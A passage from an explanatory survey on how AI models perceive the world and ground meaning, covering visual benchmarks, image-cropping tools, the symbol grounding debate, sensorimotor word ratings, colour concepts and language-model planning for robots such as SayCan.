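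The touch figures helped much less with questions about a single clip, such as whether a ball is firm. Fine-tuned accuracy on hidden properties rose only from 63.3% to 66.5%, which could be chance. A higher peak force can show which of two balls is firmer, but the glove's readings are not in calibrated units, so the model has no general knowledge linking a particular reading to "firm". The study is also small, and the benefit of touch over video ranged from 0 to 12 points depending on which participant the researchers held out.

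### How well current models see

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), from Google, tests how reliably 18 models answer 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four closely related versions. The five best models answered 96 to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. The human raters averaged 90.8%, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

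The models did less well on consistency. For a stricter score, a model had to answer all four versions in a family correctly on each of four attempts, and the same five models did this for 85.8% of families on average. If errors were independent, a model with 97% accuracy would get all 16 answers right only 61% of the time, so the errors must cluster in particular questions that a model tends to get wrong repeatedly.

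*Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers on the exam. The main types were mistakes about position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounted objects (23%). Images appear in 316 of the 544 questions (58%), so wrong answers were at least about twice as common on questions with images as on questions without.

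The exam is a weaker guide to how often models misperceive things in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only starting questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong. Selection matters even more in *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which collected 2,876 visual questions that three people had all answered correctly, and removed those that models already solved reliably. The best of eight models, GPT-6 Astra, got 65.6% right in at least one of three attempts. On counting questions, no model exceeded 27.5%. The two tests' overall scores aren't comparable, but both suggest that models are weak at counting.

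In *Humanity's First Exam*, more reasoning before the answer helped far less with images than with text. The encoder may have already lost the relevant detail, which reasoning can't restore, or the detail may have reached the language model and gone unused, as with the voices. The scores are consistent with either explanation. People answered the questions from the same pictures, so the original images contained enough information. The models could not run code, so it is unclear how many of the errors they could have avoided by cropping or enlarging the image.

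## What image tools add to what a model already sees

A model that can crop and enlarge a picture no longer depends on its first view. In this method, which researchers call *thinking with images*, the model views a picture, uses a program to process it, and reasons from the result. *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels* (Shao, Yang et al., 2026) credits OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini with introducing the method on a large scale in 2025.

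Some models have a single crop-and-zoom tool. Others call specialised programs that read printed text, find objects or turn a chart into a table. Thyme and DeepEyesV2, two open agents with seven billion parameters each, write Python code that can edit the picture and do calculations.

### Why a crop can contain new information

Suppose the tomato grower sends a photograph 8,000 pixels wide and asks what the label on one pot says. To save tokens, the software shrinks the picture to a width of 1,000 pixels before the encoder receives it. This shrinks the label from 160 pixels wide to 20, too narrow for a line of print to be legible. The model can still make out a white label, so it requests the region around it by giving two corners, say (600, 400) and (725, 525) on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The program crops this region from the original file. The crop is 1,000 pixels wide, so it doesn't need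 shrinking, and the encoder receives the label at its full 160 pixels.

By the data-processing inequality, no processing of the small copy could have recovered the print, but the crop comes from the original file. If the grower's original photograph had been only 1,000 pixels wide, the same crop would contain no new detail, and any gain from it would be computation-bound.

Video has the same problem with brief events. According to Google's *Introducing agentic video understanding with Gemini*, Gemini models sample one frame per second by default, so an event shorter than a second can fall between two frames. A tool that goes back to the video file can still find it.

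### Scores with tools, without tools and with the wrong crops

Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, tested six open models on questions about small details in pictures. They ran each model with its tools and then with a prompt that offered none. In a third version, the model could request a crop but always received one of the same shape from a random other place in the picture. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the models.

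| Model | V*, no tools | V*, tools | V*, wrong crops | VisualProbe, no tools | VisualProbe, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3 | 83.3 | 83.8 | 42.9 | 42.9 |
| Thyme | 80.2 | 83.2 | 82.2 | 43.7 | 46.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2 | 91.1 | 30.4 | 36.9 | 48.6 |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3 | 87.8 | 23.6 | 33.7 | 55.0 |

Gains from image tools range from zero to 21 points. The largest is Mini-o3's on VisualProbe, a benchmark made by Mini-o3's developers. DeepEyes scored equally well with the wrong crops.

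Qwen3-VL-8B and Mini-o3 were far less accurate with the wrong crops, but the drop overstates how much they need the right ones. The models often identified a crop as the wrong region and requested another until they ran out of calls, which happened in 85% of Mini-o3's runs on V*. When Wang and colleagues made the models answer at that point, accuracy recovered somewhat but stayed well below normal.

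The researchers also measured what each single crop contributed. After a call, they read off the probability the model gave to the correct option, minus the probability it gave to the strongest wrong one. They did this once with the real crop and once with a random one:

evidence gain = gap(real crop) − gap(random crop)

The gap already exceeded 0.95 before 64% of Qwen3-VL-8B's calls, and in those cases the crop added practically nothing. In the other 36%, the average gain was 0.55, which is large on a scale where 1 means certainty of the right answer. This model seems to call the tool far more often than it needs to, but it does use what the tool returns.

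Wang and colleagues stress that most of the accuracy gain comes from a minority of runs, which they call calibrated. These make up 21% of runs for Qwen3-VL-8B and 45% for Mini-o3. The result follows partly from their definition, which counts a run as calibrated only if the model wasn't already close to certain of the correct answer and at least one crop moved it towards that answer. A tool that helps on a fifth of the questions may be working well if the model can answer most of the others unaided.

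### Problems solved with tools and without them

*With Tools or Because of Tools?* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an agent has to say what a glove in a picture of street food is made of. The agent writes a program that only displays the original picture again, and then answers. A model without tools answers correctly on the first try.

To find out how common this is, the researchers ran Thyme and DeepEyesV2 on 15 benchmarks and compared them with two tool-free settings. One was the same agent with a prompt that forbids code. The other was a separate model trained on questions from DeepEyesV2's training data, with the worked solutions rewritten to remove the tool calls. Of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools, 93.2% were also solved in at least one of the tool-free settings. For Thyme, the figure was 96.0%.

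These percentages depend heavily on how easy the benchmarks are. On V*, the two tool-free settings for DeepEyesV2 scored 80.6% and 83.2%. Even if mistakes in all three settings were independent, at least one tool-free setting would solve 1 − 0.194 × 0.168, or about 97%, of the problems that the agent solved with tools, close to the measured 96.2%. Thyme called a tool on only 804 questions, compared with 28,144 for DeepEyesV2, so its 96.0% comes mostly from comparing runs without tool calls to each other.

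A better measure is how many answers the tools corrected and how many they made wrong. On the questions where DeepEyesV2 called a tool, its answer was right only with tools in 9.3% of cases and right only without them in 9.4%. For Thyme, the figures were 4.5% and 4.0%. The tools changed a fair number of answers but brought almost no net benefit. The pattern was similar on MathVision, a set of competition problems with diagrams. Neither tool-free setting solved 25.7% of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools, yet the agent scored 28.4% with tools and 28.5% without.

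Guo and colleagues then tested whether the agents depend more on the request or the result of a tool call. In finished runs, they edited the tool calls that came before the final answer, either replacing the results with an empty placeholder or deleting the agent's requests. DeepEyesV2 depended more on its requests. On ChartQA, a set of questions about charts, it scored 88.1% with both halves, 87.1% with only the requests and 80.2% with only the results. A plausible reason is that the code in its requests already contains much of the work, such as numbers the model has read off the chart. Thyme's scores hardly changed with either edit, which is unsurprising given how few calls it made.

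Editing a finished run puts a model in a situation it never encountered in training, which could distort the result. To avoid this, Shao and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model that received a short text placeholder instead of an image each time it requested a crop, in both training and testing. After 65,000 training examples, this model averaged 71.2% on six benchmarks, while one that received real crops averaged 69.8%.

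Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to the written request, because it specifies where to look and what for. But neither version outperformed the original model, which averages 73.9% on the same six tests when answering directly, without tools or further training. The experiment shows that returning the crops brought no advantage under this training, but with no gain to explain, it can't show what makes a tool useful.

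### What a model learns from training with a crop tool

Reinforcement learning with a tool usually raises scores, and it is tempting to credit the tool. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, checked this by testing the same network with and without the tool at 21 points during training. The difference in accuracy between the two conditions breaks down exactly into four parts:

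Acc(tool) − Acc(no tool) = rescued by a call + rescued without a call − spoiled by a call − spoiled without a call

A question is rescued if the model gets it wrong without the tool and right with it, and spoiled if the reverse happens. Some answers change even when the model doesn't call the tool, because the tool's description in the prompt can affect the model. If calls rescue 5 questions out of 100 and spoil 3, and the description rescues 1 and spoils 1, the tool raises accuracy by two percentage points.

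The researchers trained two models on about 15,000 questions. In both, over 70% of the change during training also appeared when the model had no tool. As training went on, tool calls made fewer correct answers wrong, but the number of wrong answers they corrected levelled off in one model and fell in the other.

Practice with the tool doesn't seem to have caused the tool-free improvement. When Ma and colleagues repeated the training without the tool, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 64.4% on tool-free tests, compared with 63.6% after training with the tool. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 67.8% after training without the tool and 68.1% after training with it. Rewarding the models for correct answers to many questions about pictures was apparently enough to produce the improvement.

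The 70% describes only the change since training began, so it doesn't measure what the tool is worth. Qwen3-VL-8B had learned to crop before the study. It scored 53.0% without the tool and 61.2% with it, apparently before the additional training. This roughly eight-point advantage then shrank as the model got better at answering without the tool.

The crop tool could also have helped more. Ma and colleagues examined questions that Qwen2.5-VL-7B still got wrong at the end of training. In 82 of 100 cases where the model had not called the tool, they judged that it should have. In 99 cases where it had called the tool, it cropped the wrong region 52 times, and 37 times it had the right region in view but still answered wrongly.

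### Rerunning the tool on the encoder's copy

Cui, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-to-Self*, explain why a model can learn to do without a tool on some questions and not on others. They start with questions that a model gets wrong alone and right when it receives a tool's output. They then shrink each picture exactly as the model's own software does, enlarge it back, and run the tool on this blurred copy. In symbols, a question is computation-bound if

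answer(T(U(Φ(I)))) = correct answer

where I is the original picture, Φ the shrinking, U the enlarging and T the tool. If the grower's label is still legible to a text-reading program after this treatment, the detail was in the model's input all along and the model failed to use it. If the program can no longer read the label, the question is information-bound.

Next, Cui and colleagues trained two copies of a model on the same data, one with tools and one without, and tested both without tools. They counted how often the copy trained with tools solved a question that the other failed. This share rose to about 19% during training and then fell to 14% on computation-bound questions, but stayed at about 2% on information-bound ones. The boundary between the two types lay roughly where the decisive detail was as large as one of the encoder's patches. When the researchers raised the input resolution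 for the information-bound questions, the model learned to answer them without tools almost as well as the computation-bound ones.

This fits the theory, but 19% is probably too high an estimate of what the model learned from the tool. The researchers counted questions that only the tool-trained copy solved, without subtracting those that only the other copy solved. Any two training runs differ on some borderline questions. The 2% doesn't measure this variation, because questions missing their decisive detail are rarely borderline. Ma and colleagues found nearly the same tool-free accuracy after training with and without a tool, which also suggests that the net effect is small.

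The test can err in both directions. A text-reading program built for sharp print may fail on a blurred copy that still contains enough information. The test also reproduces only the shrinking of the picture, but the encoder network can then lose further distinctions, as CLIP does with some pairs of images. The test can therefore classify a question as computation-bound even though the language model never receives the detail.

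### Using a tool only during training

If a tool's output can be worked out from what the model already receives, the model might learn to produce that output itself. Cui and colleagues built a method on this idea, called Tool-to-Self, that uses three programs. One reads text, one converts charts into tables, and one finds and crops objects.

The researchers first select computation-bound questions. For information-bound questions, they raise the image resolution where possible and discard those that remain information-bound. The model then learns from worked solutions to write tool requests and to predict what the tool will return. Training for search agents instead masks the returned documents, so the model doesn't learn to predict them. The difference makes sense because a picture determines what a chart in it shows, but a question doesn't determine what a web page contains.

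During reinforcement learning, the software runs the tool less and less often. The chance that it carries out a request falls steadily from 100% to zero over the first 500 of 600 steps. When the software withholds the tool, the model has to write the output itself and continue from there. Meanwhile the real tool runs out of the model's sight, and the reward includes a term for how closely the two outputs match:

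reward = correct answer + 0.5 × similarity to the real output

The tool's real output also helps train the network to answer without the tool. When the network receives this output, it gives somewhat different probabilities for the next token, and training pulls the tool-free version's probabilities towards them. The software skips this step if the network gets the answer wrong with the real output.

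The table compares variants of the method, all tested without tools. The score averages three groups of benchmarks. The last column shows the share of computation-bound questions that each variant solved but a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning did not.

| Training | Average score | Questions absorbed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 70.8 | – |
| Tool-to-Self | 74.3 | 42% |
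| No practice at predicting outputs before reinforcement learning | 71.5 | 18% |
| No reward for similar outputs | 73.0 | 30% |
| Tool removed all at once at step 250 | 72.5 | 27% |

The finished model is also 3.6 times as fast as one that runs the tools. A simpler method, which only trained the model to imitate a version of itself that had the tools' outputs, reached 73.0. Most of the 3.5-point gain therefore seems to come from learning with the tools' outputs in some form, and a smaller part from the gradual withdrawal.

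Some models with tools still score higher than Tool-to-Self, and Cui and colleagues suggest that this is because their tools supply detail that the encoder loses. Other results on V* support this explanation. Mini-o3 scored 88.2% with its crops, compared with 85.2% for Tool-to-Self, but fell to 82.3% without tools in tests by Wang and colleagues. The explanation fails on OCRBench, which tests reading text in pictures. Thyme beat Tool-to-Self there by 86.3% to 81.2%, but Guo and colleagues found that Thyme did slightly better with its tools forbidden.

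### Frontier models in 2026

All five studies used open models with four to eight billion parameters. They also all relied partly on V*, which has only 191 questions, so one percentage point is about two answers. Larger models may be better at deciding when to crop. They may also accept higher-resolution pictures, which would leave less for a crop to add. Outsiders can't easily repeat the experiments on closed models because, as Wang and colleagues point out, the companies don't let them swap the returned images or read the token probabilities.

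The companies' own figures are harder to interpret. Google's *Introducing Agentic Vision in Gemini 3 Flash* reports that letting the model run code on images improves quality by 5 to 10% on most vision benchmarks, a more consistent gain than the small open models showed. But this overall figure doesn't show how much of the gain comes from recovering detail in the original file and how much comes from calculating with what the model had already seen, and code helps a great deal with calculations in mathematics. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind gives Gemini 3 Flash the ability to actively explore images* adds that some of the image operations did not yet work automatically at launch.

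Models have also become much better at reading pictures without tools. On Chartography, a test of chart reading, Anthropic reports tool-free scores of 44.8% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 73.4% for its successor, Fable 5.2. GPT-6 Astra scored 71.0% and Gemini 4 Carbon 72.5%. Fable 5.2, the best of these, still misses about a quarter of the test. Running the same charts through the encoder-view test would show how many of those errors a higher resolution or a crop could fix.

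## Which concepts can be learned from text alone

Everything a text-only model learns about tomatoes comes from sentences that people wrote, many of them after seeing, picking and eating tomatoes. The model cannot examine a tomato for details the sentences leave out, whereas a model that crops a photograph can recover detail from the original file. Whether a text-only model knows what "tomato" or "red" means depends partly on the definition of meaning, which philosophers dispute. Experiments can settle other parts of the question, such as whether the model's colour words are related to one another in the way the colours are.

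### The dictionary and the octopus

*Grounding* is the connection between a symbol and what it stands for in the world. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), Harnad illustrated why grounding is hard to get from symbols alone by describing someone who tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Every definition leads to more unknown characters. A person who already speaks another language might still succeed, as scholars have with ancient scripts, because they know a language and the world it describes. Harnad thinks nobody could learn a first language this way, and he compares the first-language learner's task to that of a purely symbolic computer program.

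In his proposed solution, a system first learns to pick out basic categories, such as horses and stripes, from features of its sensory input, and attaches names to them. It can then learn further words by combining these names, for example "zebra" from "a horse with stripes".

Only some words need this direct connection. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) points out that definitions stop being circular once a learner knows enough of the defining words in some other way. A tiny dictionary might define "hot" as "not cold", "cold" as "not hot", "warm" as "slightly hot" and "heater" as "a device that makes things hot". Someone who learned "hot" by feeling heat, and who knows words such as "not", "slightly" and "device", could work out the other three.

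Harnad was writing about programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) applied a similar argument to language models. In its thought experiment, two people on separate islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. An octopus that has never been on land taps the cable and learns to predict the messages well enough to pose as one of the two people. It can handle small talk, but then a bear attacks the person at the other end, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. The octopus has never encountered bears or sticks, so it can't give useful advice.

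The octopus example is less convincing as a prediction about language models than it was in 2020. The octopus sees only two people's messages, while a language model learns from a large share of everything people have written, including much about bears and sticks. A current model would give sensible advice about a bear attack. But Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate, and conclude that training on words alone can't teach it. Good advice doesn't refute that, because the conclusion follows largely from their definition.

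The definition is open to dispute. Pavlick (2023), in *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, points out that people also use symbols to calculate. Someone who invents a notation to solve a problem means something by it, even if they don't plan to show it to anyone. On this view, a model's symbols could have meaning even though the model lacks communicative intent.

### What has been proved about learning meaning from text

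Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) formalized part of the argument in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*. They started with programming languages, where meaning is easier to define. Programmers often write assertions, which are lines that check whether two expressions have the same value. A learner who only reads code could use these as clues to what the code does.

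To find out how far such clues can lead, the researchers gave an imaginary learner as many of them as it wants. Write ⟦e | κ⟧ for the value of an expression e in a context κ, which is the code around it. The learner can ask an oracle about any two expressions in any context:

ℵ(e, e′ | κ) = 1 if ⟦e | κ⟧ = ⟦e′ | κ⟧, and 0 otherwise

The learner must give each expression a representation after asking a finite number of questions. A second program, which can't consult the oracle, receives two representations and a context and decides whether the expressions have the same value in that context. If the second program is always right, the learner has *emulated* the language.

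The first theorem shows that emulation is possible for languages in which an expression has the same value wherever it occurs, as "2 + 2" does in arithmetic. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order and represents each expression by the first string that the oracle marks as equal to it. This gives "2 + 2" the same representation as "3 + 1" and a different one from "2 + 3".

The second theorem covers a family of languages in which values change with context. Each program contains a visible number n and checks whether n is smaller than a hidden number M, which is the same throughout a language. In one of the languages M is infinite, so the check is always true. A learner that tries values of n up to 1,000 in this language would get the same answers if M were 1,001, so it gives the check the same representation in both languages. But for n = 1,001 the check is true in the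 first language and false in the other, so the second program must be wrong in at least one of them. If the learner tries more values, the same problem arises with a larger M.

The proof requires the learner to make no mistakes in any context, however large the numbers get. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that the task becomes easy if n has an upper limit. With a limit of one million, for example, the learner can find M in about 20 questions by repeatedly halving the range. They also state that they have proved nothing about natural languages, although they expect a similar result to hold.

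The theorem also gives little evidence about whether senses would help. Someone with perfect eyesight who tested the program on a thousand numbers would face the same uncertainty about the next one. Knowing M would help, and an ordinary sentence could state it, but the learner in the proof receives only answers about equality.

*Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) reports that language models became substantially worse at emulating meaning when an artificial language let the same expression take different values in different contexts. This is evidence that context-dependence makes meaning harder to learn, which is a weaker claim than the impossibility in the proof.

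### Relations between words and borrowed reference

The opposing view is that much of meaning lies in relations. According to Xie and Alanwar, Piantadosi and Hill locate meaning in the relations among a system's internal states, so a model could learn important parts of it from text alone. Pavlick gives the example of "the first baby born on 1st July 2037". Nobody has met this baby, but the phrase is easy to understand from its relations to other words.

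However, relations alone can fit the world in more than one way. Suppose a model has learned only the order of the eight compass directions around a circle. Rotating the circle to any of eight positions, with or without flipping it, gives 16 ways to match the words to real directions while preserving every relation. Choosing the right one takes four bits of outside information. Pointing out north leaves two possibilities, and pointing out east as well leaves one. So two examples are enough to connect all eight words to the world if the model has already learned how the words are related. Real text narrows the choice further, for instance with the fact that the sun rises in the east, but this helps only if something connects the word "sun" to the sun.

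Words may also connect to the world through other people. Coelho Mollo and Millière, in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), argue that language models can refer to things without a body. Pavlick describes one way this could work. Her readers have never met her grandmother, Jean Pavlick, but they can refer to her by name because they learned the name from someone who has. A model that learns names from people's writing could refer to things in the same way.

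Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, start from the same dependence on people and reach a less favourable conclusion. They argue that models get around the grounding problem without solving it, by using content that people have already grounded. In their formal framework, people can reach the world through experience as well as through text, while a language model has only the text. For a given situation h, they call the model's output sound if

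P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

where P_AI(h) is the set of claims in the model's output and P_human(h) the set that an ideal reader could draw from reliable sources. Any claim outside the second set is a hallucination. A model can therefore avoid hallucinations and still be wrong if the sources are wrong.

These positions are similar in that both trace the model's connection between words and things back to human writers. They differ over whether a borrowed connection counts as the model's own. People borrow most of their connections too, since few who write about electrons or medieval kings have observed either. In practice, someone holding a tomato can check a description against the tomato itself, while a text-only model can only compare the description with other text. A model connected to a thermometer can check claims about the temperature in a greenhouse without relying on earlier writers.

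### How models and people rate the same words

Researchers can measure which distinctions a model has learned without settling what meaning is. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and models rate about 4,442 English words. The human ratings came from two existing collections. For the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated words on features such as how pleasant, exciting or concrete they are. For the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people rated how strongly they experience each word through six senses, including sensations inside the body, and through actions of five parts of the body. For example, a rater might judge how strongly they experience "flower" by smelling or with the torso.

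GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM were trained only on text, while GPT-4 and Google's Gemini were also trained on images. The researchers gave all four models nearly the same instructions as the human participants. Asking how strongly the models experienced a word produced replies that they had no body, so the researchers asked how strongly human beings experience it.

The table shows how closely the ratings from OpenAI's two models matched the human ones. A rank correlation of 1 means that model and people put the words in the same order, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. Some figures come from the study's preprint, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023), *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*

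| Feature | GPT-3.5 (text) | GPT-4 (text and images) |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasantness | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Excitement | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Concreteness | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| Ease of imagining | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| Sight | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Foot and leg actions | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| Median, 7 non-sensory features | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Median, 11 sensory and motor features | 0.35 | 0.57 |

Google's models also did better on non-sensory features. Gemini reached 0.87 for pleasantness and 0.75 for concreteness, and PaLM 0.78 for pleasantness.

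People don't fully agree with one another, so Xu and colleagues also tested whether each model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed among themselves. They found no evidence of lower agreement in 16 of 28 comparisons on non-sensory features, but in only 4 of 24 on sensory features and 2 of 20 on motor features. Those last six were all for GPT-4, which therefore matched individual people about as well as they matched each other on more than half of the sensory and motor features.

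The researchers then compared how people and models relate words to one another. For example, people's ratings place "pasta" closer to "noodles" than to "roses", although pasta and roses both have a strong smell. For OpenAI's models, the match with people was only about 0.02 lower for sensory features than for non-sensory ones, but about 0.21 lower for motor features. For Google's models, the sensory and motor matches were both more than 0.2 lower and did not differ significantly from each other. In this analysis, the evidence that models do worst on actions therefore comes mainly from OpenAI's models.

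Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for the weak motor results. People may rarely describe movements in words, or knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body. More detailed descriptions could help in the first case, but probably not in the second.

The effect of training on images is also uncertain. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most for features closely tied to sight. How closely a feature was tied to sight explained about 70% of the variation in improvement, compared with 26% for Gemini over PaLM. But GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many other ways, and GPT-3.5's low scores on visual features left more room for improvement. A cleaner test would train two models on the same text and give images to only one. Pavlick describes an attempt at this with cooking videos, which found no measurable difference between the models. She doesn't count it as evidence that images are unnecessary,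 because the text was so restricted and the researchers may have combined the text and images badly.

All four models are now old. The OpenAI ratings date from mid-2023 and the Gemini ratings come from version 1.0, so the study can't show how well current models rate words.

### Knowledge that ratings do not reveal

A low correlation doesn't prove that the information is missing from text, because a model may have learned it without using it to produce ratings. Researchers can test this by fitting a simple formula that predicts human ratings from the lists of numbers a model uses to represent words. *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts* (Chen, Parti and colleagues, 2026) collected ratings from 378 Mandarin speakers and predicted them from representations learned from text alone. The predicted and actual ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.62 across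 11 sensory and motor features.

In *Words that make SENSE*, Gupta, Mintz and Thomason (2026) did something similar for about 34,000 English words and phrases. Even with older types of word representation, based only on which words occur near each other, predictions for all 11 features were better than guessing the average rating every time. The average squared error fell from 0.028 to between 0.015 and 0.020, on a scale from 0 to 1.

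The two studies seem to disagree about taste and smell, which had the weakest correlations in Mandarin but the smallest errors in English. This is probably because they used different measures. Most words have almost nothing to do with taste or smell, so a formula that predicts ratings near zero makes small errors even if it ranks the words in the wrong order.

Further training can make models much better at giving such ratings. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, trained GPT-4o-mini on human ratings. Before this training, its ratings for sight had a correlation of −0.08 with people's, although the model accepts images. Training on English ratings raised the overall match between the model's arrangement of English words and people's from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings also raised the match for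 English words, to 0.58. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, but the model's motor ratings improved as well.

This transfer suggests that the model learned more than a list of ratings, and probably learned to use information it already had. But the improvement depended heavily on the task's format. When Wu and colleagues trained the model with questions and answers instead, its ratings barely improved, and on 5 of the 11 features they didn't improve at all. A model can therefore give human-like ratings in one format without a general grasp of what people sense and do.

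Even a model that rates concepts exactly as people do has only learned what people associate with them. Knowing how strongly people associate roses with smell wouldn't help it recognise a rose from a chemical sensor's readings.

### What models mention without prompting

Each rating covers only one feature, so ratings don't show which features a model brings up by itself. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) repeated an experiment in which people name four things that an abstract word brings to mind. "Art", for example, might bring to mind a colourful painting, a feeling of awe or a favourite concert. The researchers gave 293 abstract words to 21 models and sorted the answers into four categories: senses and movement, emotions and other inner states, social life, and word associations.

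They then checked whether models and people used each category for the same words. The best model's average correlation with people was 0.37, compared with an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people. A second experiment, with other words and categories, gave 0.33 for the best models and 0.91 for people. Models mentioned more word associations and fewer inner states than people did. Larger models weren't reliably closer to people.

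The results were very different when the same models were asked directly to rate 751 nouns on 14 features, such as colour, emotion and movement. The best model reached 0.76, against 0.89 for people, and here larger models did better. Chlapanis and colleagues also found internal features in Google's Gemma models that track some of these categories. Strengthening one of these internal features made the model mention more things from the matching category. The models therefore represent the distinctions and can use them, but when the models answer freely, they don't apply them to the same words as people do.

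A lack of images can't fully explain this gap, because the models include Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, which all accept images. Habits from training may contribute, since a model that has learned to give definitions will tend to list related words. In the first experiment, people also responded to German words, while the models responded to English translations. Another model sorted the answers, but sorting them by hand changed the correlations by only about 0.01 on average.

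### Colour without sight

Colour is a good test of what can be learned from text because researchers have measured how people perceive colours. The CIELAB system gives each colour three coordinates, chosen so that the distance between two colours roughly matches how different they look. A model can learn from text that orange lies between red and yellow, and that navy is a dark blue. If it learns enough of these relations, the distances between its representations of colour words should resemble the CIELAB distances between the colours.

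Pavlick reports that Abdou and colleagues found such a resemblance in language models, with exceptions such as "orange" and "violet", which also name a fruit and a flower. These exceptions make sense because a model must also represent a word's other uses. *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations* (Ciaccio and Rinaldi, 2025) reports that language models can also reproduce the adjectives people associate with colours.

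Another experiment by Pavlick's group tested whether a few examples could connect a model's colour words to actual colours, much as showing someone north and east lets them work out the other directions. The researchers gave models trained on text examples of the primary and secondary colours and 54 shades of pink and red. The largest models then named colours unlike the pinks and reds, such as navy, far from perfectly but significantly better than chance. This suggests that they had already learned from text a good part of how colours are arranged.

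People who have been blind from birth also learn about colour largely through language. Xu and colleagues cite studies in which such people understand and respond to colour concepts much as sighted people do. But Xie and Alanwar report that blind people agree with sighted people about most aspects of animals' appearance, and agree least about colour. This may be because people can learn how colours relate to one another from talk about any object, but have to be told the colour of a particular animal. Its size and shape are easier to infer from other things they know about it, or from touching a similar animal.

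The comparison between blind people and language models is limited because each has information the other lacks. Blind people can touch objects and move among them, which a text-only model can't. But Xie and Alanwar estimate that a person takes in 30 million to 400 million words by the age of 20, a thousandth or less of what a large language model learns from. A model should therefore pick up many more facts about the colours of particular things, including animals that blind people rarely hear described.

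A text-only model needs a camera or a person's description to find out how ripe a particular tomato is today, no matter how much it has learned about ripening.

### Do different models converge on one representation?

Text and images both contain information about the same world, so models trained on either might come to represent it in similar ways. The *Platonic representation hypothesis*, named by Minyoung Huh and colleagues in 2024, is the idea that models move towards a shared representation of reality as they improve, even when they learn from different kinds of data. If it is right, a text-only model could learn much of what it would have learned from images.

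Researchers test the hypothesis by comparing distances. If an image model places a photograph of a tomato closer to one of a pepper than to one of a hammer, a language model should place the tomato's caption closer to the pepper's than to the hammer's. Xie and Alanwar cite evidence that such distances in vision and language models match more closely as the models get larger. They also report that the middle layers of language models place inputs with the same meaning near each other, even when the inputs come from different languages or types of data.

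Stronger support comes from experiments that use a linear map to connect an image encoder to a language model trained only on text. A linear map can rotate, stretch or flatten the encoder's output but can't compute complicated new features. Pavlick reports that the language model wrote surprisingly detailed captions when the encoder had learned from both images and text. When the encoder had never learned from language, the captions were only roughly right, and in one case the model described a tennis racket as a baseball bat. Training on images alone and training on text alone had apparently led to similar broad categories. The finer agreement isn't evidence of independent convergence, because the encoder that produced the detailed captions had already learned from text.

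Chen and colleagues (2026) also found partial agreement. They compared the distances between words in people's sensory and motor ratings with the distances in ratings predicted from text, and found a correlation of 0.54.

Agreement between models may not mean that they represent the world accurately. In *The Grounding Gap*, descriptions of abstract words by models from different companies resembled one another much more than they resembled people's. The models may have become similar because they learned from similar text by similar methods. However, these results concern only what models write, and their internal representations could be closer to people's than their answers are.

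The strongest version of the hypothesis also conflicts with the limits on what each kind of data contains. Models trained on different kinds of data can learn the same distinctions only if both kinds contain some trace of them. In the touch experiments, for example, glove readings helped models compare objects whose differences were hardly visible in the video.

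## Controlling robots and other physical equipment

A model can learn from text that a ripe tomato comes off the vine with a gentle twist. To pick one, a system also has to locate the tomato, move a hand there and twist with the right force. Engineers have connected models to robot bodies in three main ways: the model chooses among ready-made skills, turns camera images into motor commands, or specifies where the robot should put its gripper at each step.

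### Choosing among ready-made skills

SayCan, a Google system from April 2022, used a language model only as a planner. The robot already had a list of skills, such as finding a rag or picking it up, each with its own control software. The robotics newsletter Understanding Robots explains that the model could break a job like cleaning up a spill into these steps, and that its general knowledge helped it avoid using a placemat as a rag.

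The language model worked from text, so it could propose a step that the robot couldn't carry out at that moment. SayCan therefore multiplied two estimates for each skill:

score(skill) = p(skill is a useful next step | instruction) × p(skill succeeds | current state)

The language model supplied the first estimate, and a network trained on robot experience supplied the second from the robot's camera image. Suppose the language model gives "pick up the rag" 0.6 and "find a rag" 0.3. No rag is in view, so the network estimates their chances of success at 0.1 and 0.9. Multiplying the two estimates gives scores of 0.06 and 0.27, so the robot looks for a rag.

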